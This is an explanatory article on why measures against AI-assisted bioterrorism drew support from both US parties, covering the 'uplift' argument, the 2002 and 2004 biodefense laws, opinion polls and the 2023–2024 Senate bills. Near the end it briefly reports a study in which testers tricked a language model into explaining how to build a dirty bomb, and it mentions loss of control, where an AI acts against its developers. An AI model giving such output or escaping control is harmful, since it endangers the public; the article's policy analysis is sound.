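# Why the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism drew support from both US parties

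## The bioterrorism argument about AI, and how to tell whether the parties agree

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a germ or toxin to kill or frighten people. It is AI-assisted when the attacker relied on an AI system for part of the scientific work. Since 2023, both Republicans and Democrats in the United States have proposed measures to prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism, while AI bias, misinformation and job losses have divided them more. Some of these measures would only require a federal agency to write a report, while others would impose rules on the companies that build the most powerful AI models and penalize those that break them. How much the parties agree depends a good deal on which measures one counts.

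The argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Officials usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

### The argument step by step

The materials and technology needed to make a biological weapon often overlap with those of ordinary biological research, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, so having them does not identify someone as a terrorist. But most people lack the skill to make such a weapon, and the argument about AI begins there. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that scientists usually acquire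 at the laboratory bench and seldom manage to write down.

The next step in the argument is that an AI model might supply some of what is missing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose systems can give detailed instructions, simplify technical procedures and help a user work out why an experiment failed. They let a novice find and understand information faster than an internet search would, and they can pass on some kinds of tacit knowledge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the political version of this point from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a sophisticated biological attack.

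Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for an explicit comparison between similar users, for instance some with AI assistance and others with conventional sources and tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

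The last step concerns scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts conventional weapons, whose effects stay local, with engineered pathogens that can copy themselves and spread around the world. Congress had heard a similar warning about mass casualties long before the AI debate, though it concerned anthrax, which does not readily spread between people. In May 2002 Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, cited an official 1993 estimate that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people (Congressional Record, 2002).

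The steps combine roughly as a product:

*expected deaths = number of people who attempt an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths from a success*

AI mainly affects the middle term, the chance that an attempt succeeds, though it might also raise the first by tempting more people to try. Because the last term, the harm from a successful attack, may be so large, someone who thinks the middle term is tiny and that AI raises it only slightly can still want a safeguard. Critics mostly focus on the middle term too, arguing that reading about a procedure is very different from carrying it out and that a chatbot cannot give someone laboratory skill. Others answer that the critics overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. In October 2025 the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called the evidence "limited and contested".

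The argument leaves open where to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists safeguards on access to models, laboratory practice, screening, monitoring and public-health response as parts of one pathway. A senator could accept every step of the argument and still conclude that the government should buy more vaccine and leave AI companies alone.

### Victims, culprits and remedies

A biological attack could hit anyone, and no constituency stands to gain from one. AI bias, by contrast, hurts particular groups. A hiring program might mark down applicants of one race or sex, and an argument about that program soon becomes part of the long-running dispute over discrimination law. When software replaces workers, the workers lose and their employers or customers may gain. The parties may not even agree on who the victims of misinformation are, since one side may think a voter has been deceived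 while the other considers the same voter well informed.

The risks differ just as much in who causes them. Nobody in American politics defends bioterrorists, but an employer who replaces staff with software may be acting lawfully, a program may be biased without anyone intending harm, and the people who spread political falsehoods can include a party's own voters and candidates.

To guard against bioterrorism, a developer can test a model on a fairly narrow range of dangerous subjects and train it to refuse certain requests. The refusals will sometimes hinder legitimate biologists, but the aim is easy to state. By contrast, a rule against misinformation requires someone to decide what is false, a rule against bias requires a standard of fairness, and help for displaced workers requires someone to pay for it. Political scientists would call protection from bioterrorism a valence issue, where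 nearly everyone shares the goal and parties compete over who will achieve it. They would place the other harms nearer to position issues, where parties want different outcomes.

The contrast weakens once a remedy becomes compulsory. The terrorist is the culprit, but the duty to test or withhold a model would fall on an AI company that may have harmed nobody. That company can object to the cost or warn that it will fall behind rivals, as any other regulated business would.

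Loss of control is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot stop. In AI-assisted bioterrorism, the system does what a malicious user asks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classes this as harm "without autonomous misalignment", meaning that the system does not pursue aims of its own. The two dangers can overlap in principle, since a system out of control might also use biological weapons. But a legislator can take the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism seriously without having a view on whether AI systems might escape human control.

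### What Congress did after the anthrax attacks

Both parties had dealt with bioterrorism well before they dealt with AI. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people and closing a Senate office building for three months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the anthrax attacks strained the public health system even though they were small compared with the scenarios experts had imagined. By May 2002, the FBI had interviewed more than 5,000 people without finding the culprit.

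Congress responded by passing the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, described it in the Congressional Record as a $4.6 billion programme, with $1.6 billion in grants to the states and $520 million for hospitals. The act also provided for enough smallpox vaccine for every American and gave federal regulators new powers over imported food.

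Kennedy told the Senate that the government did not even know who possessed anthrax in the United States, so the act also required laboratories to register if they held anthrax, smallpox or any of more than 30 other deadly pathogens. They had to register with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or, for animal diseases, the Department of Agriculture. The Justice Department would screen the staff who handled the pathogens. Possession without registration carried up to five years in prison. Feinstein had sponsored these provisions with Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, after an earlier bill with Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican.

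Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches, so the Project BioShield Act of 2004 promised them a federal buyer and authorised $5.6 billion over ten years for the purchases. The act also allowed HHS to release unapproved drugs in an emergency. It covered harm from "any biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear agent", a grouping that AI policymakers later adopted as CBRN. The text, in the Congressional Record (2004), also contains a small forerunner of the AI bills. It ordered the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to assess the threat from technology that would make "bioengineered strains of biological agents" possible within ten years.

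Hardly anyone voted against either law.

| Vote | Date | Yes–no | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 act, House, first passage | 12 December 2001 | 418–2 | 2 Republicans |
| 2002 act, House, final text | 22 May 2002 | 425–1 | 1 Republican |
| 2002 act, Senate, final text | 23 May 2002 | 98–0 | none |
| BioShield, Senate | 19 May 2004 | 99–0 | none |
| BioShield, House, final text | 14 July 2004 | 414–2 | 2 Republicans |

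The Congressional Record confirms the totals for the first House vote, the 2002 Senate vote and the 2004 House vote. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00099* gives the 99–0 total. *ROLL 100*, an archived list of House roll calls, shows that the measure passed the House's final vote in 2002 as roll call 189, but the total for that vote comes from the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica's pages *House Vote 493*, *House Vote 189* and *House Vote 376* also give each dissenter's party. Ron Paul, a Republican from Texas, voted no in all three House votes.

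These laws gave several federal departments ongoing duties in biological defence. HHS and the Department of Agriculture kept the register of dangerous pathogens, and HHS bought vaccines and drugs for the national stockpile. BioShield required HHS, Homeland Security and Defense to coordinate their work against all four kinds of agent, and each had to name an official responsible for that coordination. When members of Congress began to worry about AI and pathogens, there were already departments they could refer the problem to.

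The two parties also had practice working together. Kennedy and Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican, began studying the country's readiness in 1998, and Congress passed their first law on it in 2000, before the anthrax letters. After September 2001, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Billy Tauzin, and its senior Democrat, John Dingell, met agency officials together to ask where they were unprepared. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, called such consultation "all too rare in the current Congress" in the House debate of 22 May (Congressional Record, 2002). Congress has since regularly extended BioShield through preparedness laws that both parties backed, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group. Two Democrats who voted for BioShield also sponsored AI bills in 2023: Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who had a proposal included in the 2002 act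 when he was a congressman, and Anna Eshoo of California, who spoke for BioShield in 2004.

The precedent is a limited guide to AI policy. Congress acted in 2002 after people had died and the Senate had been a target, whereas legislators considering AI are being urged to act on an attack that has not happened. Most of what Congress approved in 2002 and 2004 sent money to states, hospitals and drug companies, which seldom lobby against receiving it. Even so, Dingell recorded that Congress had refused to give the Bush administration the permanent, unlimited appropriation it wanted for BioShield. The closest parallel to a rule for AI developers is the laboratory register, which imposed a real burden on people who had done nothing wrong. But the register passed as part of a large, popular package, so the vote does not show how many senators would have supported it alone.

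### Four levels of agreement

Measures against a risk differ in how much they require. The least demanding step a politician can take is to name the risk, in a speech or by sponsoring a bill, which changes nobody's duties. Ordering a study requires an agency to monitor something or write a report, usually by a deadline, but companies can carry on as before. The government may also arrange voluntary tests, in which officials examine a company's model with its consent. These tests require staff and expertise, and the company can still decline to take part or ignore the results. Only an enforceable duty compels a company or laboratory to act, because it faces a penalty if it doesn't.

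Support tends to shrink as a measure demands more, because more people have a reason to object. The laboratory register of 2002 was an enforceable duty, while BioShield's order to the Comptroller General was for a study. BioShield's drug purchases fit none of the four levels, since paying a company to do something is different from requiring it, so the 414–2 vote for BioShield is weak evidence that the parties would agree to regulate anyone.

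A measure's wording is only part of the evidence of whether the parties agree. How far it advanced also matters, because a single member of Congress can introduce a bill and most bills never become law. A committee vote is stronger evidence than an introduction, a recorded vote of a whole chamber is stronger still, and a duty that has been enforced is the strongest.

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act shows the difference. Two Democrats, Markey (by then a senator) and Eshoo, introduced it in their respective chambers in July 2023, he with Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and she with Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. According to the summary in Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), the bill would have required the preparedness office of HHS to monitor how people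 could use AI to develop new pathogens and to report on the risks. A companion bill from the two senators called for a strategy from HHS within 180 days of enactment. The sponsorship suggests agreement between the parties, but neither summary mentions any duty for AI companies.

Markey said at the time that health security "isn't a Democrat or Republican issue", as Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The bill's introduction is weak evidence for this, though he may be right. Introducing the bill showed that four of the 535 members of Congress, two from each party, were willing to name the risk. If Congress had passed it, the members would have agreed only to order a study.

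## What Republicans and Democrats say about different AI harms

Surveys offer another way to check Markey's claim that health security belongs to neither party, because they cover thousands of people rather than four sponsors. The results only partly support the common view that other AI harms divide the parties more than biological weapons do. Republicans and Democrats both worry that AI will take jobs, and party affiliation poorly predicts which local officials expect AI to spread misinformation. Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what the government should do.

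### Biological weapons and other catastrophes

Recent polls offer only indirect evidence on whether Republicans and Democrats agree about AI-assisted bioterrorism. The closest question comes from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted on 16–18 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The second worry includes bioterrorism, but also fraud and hacking. CBS News also reported that views on AI in general did not closely follow partisanship. Without figures for each party on biological weapons, the public's agreement about them can only be inferred from these broader findings.

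Some of those related questions have figures by party. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI. The table shows the share who called each one a "high risk". The last row shows the share who thought AI was bad for society. The figures come from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a copy of the ABC News report published by The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire station.

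| Consequence of AI | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
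| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |

Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to call extinction a high risk, even though it would kill members of both parties. So a danger that threatens everyone isn't enough to make the parties agree. However, respondents were judging how likely extinction is, and a Republican who thinks the risk is low may still want the government to guard against it.

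The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked more directly about goals. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both goals (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competing with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

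The AP-NORC result makes it a little more plausible that voters of both parties would also want the government to stop bioterrorists, though keeping AI under human control would not by itself do that.

### Jobs and bias

The same AP-NORC result counts against the idea that job losses divide the parties. Protecting workers drew about as much support as human control did, including from most people in both parties. In the poll by ABC News and its partners, majorities of both parties also said AI posed a high risk to many jobs. The wide gap in that poll was over economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans considered a high risk. Many Republicans may expect AI to eliminate jobs but not think of the result as inequality, or not expect it to last, though the poll does not show which explanation is right.

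The most useful public survey on AI bias also asked about safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. They asked how important various features were "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The features included safety, meaning measures to stop the AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", and an effort to find and reduce bias so that the AI treats different groups fairly.

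Americans rated safety 5.65 on average and bias reduction 5.54, a small difference given that individual answers to both questions typically varied by more than a point and a half. The gap was larger among Germans, who rated safety 5.29 and bias reduction 4.75. Americans cared most about accuracy (6.02) and least about having AI portray an ideal society (4.55).

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found little support for their expectation that Republicans would accept safety measures more readily than measures against bias. They had expected this because Republican politicians have attacked content moderation as ideological but have often spoken up for security. Democrats in the United States and Green supporters in Germany rated all four features, including safety, higher than other people did. The link between party and support for reducing bias was also weaker in the United States than in Germany.

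The study is only loosely about bioterrorism. Its explanation of safety mentions instructions for engineering pathogens, but the question would also cover a chatbot that produced abuse or helped someone commit tax fraud. Respondents were also describing what they looked for in a product. Someone can prefer a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests and still oppose a law that requires it to.

### What local officials expected and what they wanted done

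Expectations about AI and preferred remedies diverge most clearly in a survey of elected officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The non-profit CivicPulse randomly sampled officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The sample included 371 Democrats and 582 Republicans, counting those who leaned towards each party. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022. The second wave closed before Markey and Eshoo introduced their biosecurity bill, so the survey records opinion before most of the federal debate about AI and biological weapons.

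Of the officials surveyed, 69% expected AI to increase misinformation between 2025 and 2050, and 48% expected it to reduce the number of local jobs, while 17% expected more jobs. Party made almost no difference to either answer, or to whether officials expected more bias and discrimination. On bias, 28% chose the neutral answer and 21% said they didn't know. Hatz and colleagues counted "don't know" as neutral in their main analysis, which could hide a modest gap between the parties. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them, 21 more relationships across the study became statistically significant.

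Republican and Democratic officials disagreed more when asked about policy. They rated how much they agreed that AI should be regulated, and that particular federal policies would benefit the country, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers estimated how the answers varied with party, controlling for factors such as age, education, gender and the local vote for Joe Biden in 2020. Some of their results follow, with the gap between the parties calculated from each coefficient.

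| Policy | Party coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Democrats' lead over Republicans, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI in general | −0.363 | −0.473 to −0.252 | 0.73 |
| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | −0.307 | −0.446 to −0.168 | 0.61 |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring and promotion | −0.386 | −0.561 to −0.211 | 0.77 |
| Retraining for unemployed workers | −0.281 | −0.422 to −0.139 | 0.56 |
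| Wage subsidies where wages fall | −0.642 | −0.790 to −0.494 | 1.28 |
| Universal basic income | −0.859 | −1.015 to −0.703 | 1.72 |

Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the coefficient of −0.386 for hiring audits means that each step along that scale lowers the predicted answer by 0.386 points. Republicans are two steps from Democrats, so the gap between them is 0.77 points, or about three-quarters of the distance from "somewhat agree" to the neutral answer. These gaps are for 2022, because the model has a separate term for any change in the party gap by 2023.

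The minus signs show that Republicans were less supportive in every case. The signs for general regulation, hiring audits and retraining are the same in the paper's text and its table, but the figure for wage subsidies is +0.642 in the text and −0.642 in the table. The text must be missing a minus sign, because the whole confidence interval in the table lies below zero and the sentence in the text lists policies that Republicans supported less.

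The partisan gap on hiring audits is barely larger than the gap on whether to regulate AI at all, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so bias does not seem to be an unusually partisan harm. The big gaps concern money, above all universal basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum. Retraining also addresses job losses, but it divided the parties much less, and 76% of all the officials supported it. The dispute over jobs therefore seems to depend heavily on which remedy is proposed.

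The survey is less helpful on safety. Its one question on the subject combined safe, robust and fair systems, so a Republican who wanted protection from dangerous AI but disliked fairness rules could not express both views. None of the 15 specific policies dealt with biological weapons or misinformation. The officials agreed in expecting more misinformation, but the survey can't show whether they would have agreed on a response. Each official also saw only five of the 15 policies. The researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, which is reasonable but makes small differences between policies harder to trust. Local officials may also differ from members of Congress, who face more lobbying and more pressure from party leaders.

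### Regulation in general

The share of Republican officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties therefore halved, from 32 points to 16. The model's estimate of the gap also fell, from 0.73 to 0.44 on the five-point scale, but that narrowing was not statistically significant. Because the researchers interviewed different officials each year, part of it may reflect who answered.

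Three years later the general public still differed by party on how fast AI should develop. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The Los Angeles Times reported that about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The gap of roughly 25 points was much wider than the gap on whether AI threatens people's ability to make their own decisions.

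A large international survey found that support for AI regulation did not differ significantly between people on the left and right when the analysis accounted for factors such as age, income and how risky people thought AI was. It did not compare Republicans with Democrats. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. The others lived in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and support was strong in every country.

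This is limited evidence about American parties. Americans made up only about a seventh of the sample, so a real divide among them might not show up in the average, especially if the left and right differed in the opposite direction elsewhere. Left and right also mean different things in Brazil, China and the United States. And if American conservatives considered AI less risky than liberals did, as the ABC News figures on extinction suggest, controlling for perceived risk would remove part of the gap we want to measure.

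Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which they showed people pairs of invented regulations and asked them to choose one from each. The regulations varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People picked safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, and Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety. The results were similar for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and ideology again made no difference to the choices.

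To test whether naming a biological threat brings the parties together, researchers would have to randomise which danger people read about. They could show some people a message about AI-assisted bioterrorism and others a message about biased hiring, then ask everyone about the same safety law. If the bioterrorism message raised Republican support more than the hiring message did, while Democrats responded about equally to both, that would be good evidence that the choice of danger matters. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of the regulation, so their experiment does not test this. An ordinary poll cannot test it either, because people who worry about bioterrorism may already differ in other ways from people who worry about bias.

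### How much voters cared in November 2026

People may say yes to a pollster's question about a subject they otherwise hardly think about. Two polls on the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress, differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in his firm's post-election survey, at 1%, as reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

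The two numbers are probably compatible, because a voter can call AI a major factor along with several other issues and may well name something else when asked what drove their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The 1% figure is the better guide to how many people would change their vote over AI alone. Even so, when Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

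Neither figure measures concern about biological weapons, and much of the anger was about the data centres themselves. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, so a vote against a data centre was not necessarily a vote for testing AI models.

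Data centres may also have given Democrats an advantage that AI in general did not. The campaign group Climate Power released an exit poll by Hart Research that put Democrats 21 points ahead on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, so the figure deserves some caution. A month before the election, the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

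### Costs and party leaders

Pollsters seldom ask people to make trade-offs. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll could say that human control, jobs, growth and the environment were all very important without choosing between them. Answers can then conflict, as in the CBS News poll, where most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow AI development down. A safety law might force a choice between those wishes, and the poll gives little indication of which one people would give up.

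Lundgren and Tallberg did better on this point, because their respondents had to trade innovation against safety. But the regulations were hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a job or a useful product. Local votes have real consequences, because rejecting a data centre can mean losing tax revenue and construction work. Mills reported that the side opposing development still won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the 2026 midterms. This suggests that many voters will give up some economic benefit to stop a project near their homes. The results don't show whether they would accept a slower or more expensive AI model to make a biological attack less likely.

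A poll also cannot show whether agreement would survive opposition from a party's leaders. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on issues that already divide the parties, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians. Data centres are a partial exception. President Trump strongly supported building them, but in the August survey 52% of Republicans opposed having one in their community, along with 67% of independents and 76% of Democrats. Republican opposition might have been higher without his support, and people can judge a local building for themselves. Few voters will examine an AI model's knowledge of virology, so they may rely more on politicians they trust.

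Opinion can shift quickly. A September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found the public evenly split on data centres, with 44% in support, but within about a year the public had come to oppose them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

Voters can also disagree with their party on an issue and still vote for it. CBS News reported that most Republicans in the exit polls said they did not want a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican politician who opposed safeguards against AI-assisted bioterrorism might therefore lose very few votes, even if most Republican voters wanted them.

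## Senate proposals of 2023 and 2024 limited to mass-casualty weapons

Between July 2023 and December 2024, small groups of senators from both parties made proposals on AI and biological weapons, though few voters were likely to reward or punish them for their position on the subject. The first bills would only have ordered the health department to assess the danger and plan for it. The last would have let the federal government ban a model and imprison anyone who knowingly released it anyway.

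### The hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on how Congress should regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

Amodei told the senators that AI already posed risks of bias, privacy violations and misinformation. He expected misuse of AI in science, above all in biology, in two to three years, and threats from autonomous systems later. He asked the senators to concentrate on misuse in biology and similar fields because that risk was both near and severe.

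Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They examined whether AI models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years without added safeguards.

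The senators had to take much of this on trust. Amodei only outlined the findings and offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more, so the public could not check how many steps the models had completed or how the testers had judged them. His forecast also assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. But he was asking for mandatory safety tests that would bind his own company, and he conceded that they might slow AI development substantially.

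Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that both Democratic and Republican senators expressed alarm about malevolent uses of AI, especially biological attack. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), however, four senators spoke and only Blumenthal discussed biological weapons. He warned of "pandemic-grade viruses" in his opening statement and later asked whether the law should require testers to have real expertise, since Anthropic had used biosecurity specialists while another company had apparently relied on graduate students. He was partly worried about loss of control rather than terrorism, as he imagined an AI system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own".

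Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. On national security, he asked about computer chips and what would happen to their supply if China invaded Taiwan. He also pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic and on Kenyan contractors who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent text for ChatGPT. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hawley's office summarized his questions as being about Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs. The other Republican who spoke, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked about privacy and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, focused on elections and scams.

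Blumenthal ended by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room, but he meant agreement that the federal government should have a role. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms, and Klobuchar said she was working with Hawley on some of her election legislation. Cooperation between the parties on AI was therefore fairly common in the summer of 2023, and it extended to harms unrelated to weapons.

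### The health bills of Markey, Budd, Eshoo and Crenshaw

Markey and Budd, both members of the Senate's health committee, had announced their two bills a week before the hearing. Budd warned that AI might produce biological or chemical threats and said the government "must not be caught flat-footed", FedScoop reported. In announcing their House bill, Eshoo and Crenshaw raised the possibility of someone using AI to bring back some of history's worst pathogens (Vote Smart, *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*).

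The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* would have required even less of the health department than Akin's summary implies. According to its entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, the department's preparedness office would have had to assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, deliberately or by accident. It would also have had to start "strategic initiatives or activities" in response. These "may include" regular monitoring and a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, but neither was required, so the office could have complied without publishing its findings. The companion bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have required the department to send its strategy to Congress.

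Neither chamber voted on the Risk Assessment Act. The American Institute of Physics's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists Budd as the only Senate cosponsor and the bill's introduction as the only Senate action. The House version went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and saw no action after 21 July 2023, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The idea may have advanced a little further than the bill, since the health committee approved Markey's provisions on climate change and AI, presumably as part of a larger bill, according to Office of Senator Edward Markey's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks*.

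### The framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 a different group of senators went beyond studies and proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, made the proposal with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, in a letter to the four leaders of the Senate's working group on AI.

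*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) contains the letter and the senators' statements. Under the framework, the federal government would oversee the hardware used for AI, the development of models and their release to users. The senators left open whether a single agency or a body coordinating several agencies would do this. The overseer would revisit the requirements regularly as the technology changed.

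The framework would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The senators described these models as "still yet to be developed". That made the framework easier to support, because no company would have had to withdraw or change a product already on sale.

The senators' framework left out disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and the future of work, but they wrote that solutions to these problems would be important. They described the framework as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. A Democrat who wanted rules on biased hiring software and a Republican who opposed them could therefore both sign without changing their positions.

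In their letter, the senators cited several studies that found AI could help with a biological attack, but they conceded that a determined person, particularly one with some training, could already find much of the information online. They worried more about a single tool that gathered the information and explained it to people without expertise.

### From framework to bill

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024, with the other three senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors. The bill settled most of what the framework had left open.

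| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Republicans, one Democrat, one independent | The same four and another Democrat |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four and radiological |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, if general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work |
| Overseer | An agency or a coordinating body | A new office in the Commerce Department, with staff on loan from other agencies |
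| Other AI harms | Left to other proposals | No compulsory tests, but regular studies of new risks |

The hardware rules would have required owners to report the location of any data centre that was built to train such models and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a centre of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Companies that sold advanced chips or rented out computing power would have had to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who might threaten national security.

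During development, companies would have had to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous output from a model. Before release, each company would have had to run a test designed by the new office and send in the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them and could have banned the model if the company had not done enough to reduce the risk. The company could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

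The test would have made the idea of uplift part of the law. The office would have had to set a "baseline risk", defined as what a person could do without a covered frontier model, and design the companies' test to show whether a new model raised the risk above that baseline. But someone without a covered model might still have a smaller one, so the baseline would rise as small models improved. A new model could then seem to add little danger even though the total danger had grown.

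The sponsors promised companies "a presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office. That phrase does not appear in the bill, but the text does lean toward approval. It allowed the review office to review a model but did not require it to. It also did not explicitly require a company to wait for the result before releasing the model, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

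### What the sponsors took from counterterrorism

In the April letter, the senators drew some of their evidence from counterterrorism, citing officials at the National Counterterrorism Center, the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and the director of the FBI. They also described a study in which testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, and quoted its author on what a "would-be terrorist" might learn by tricking a public model.

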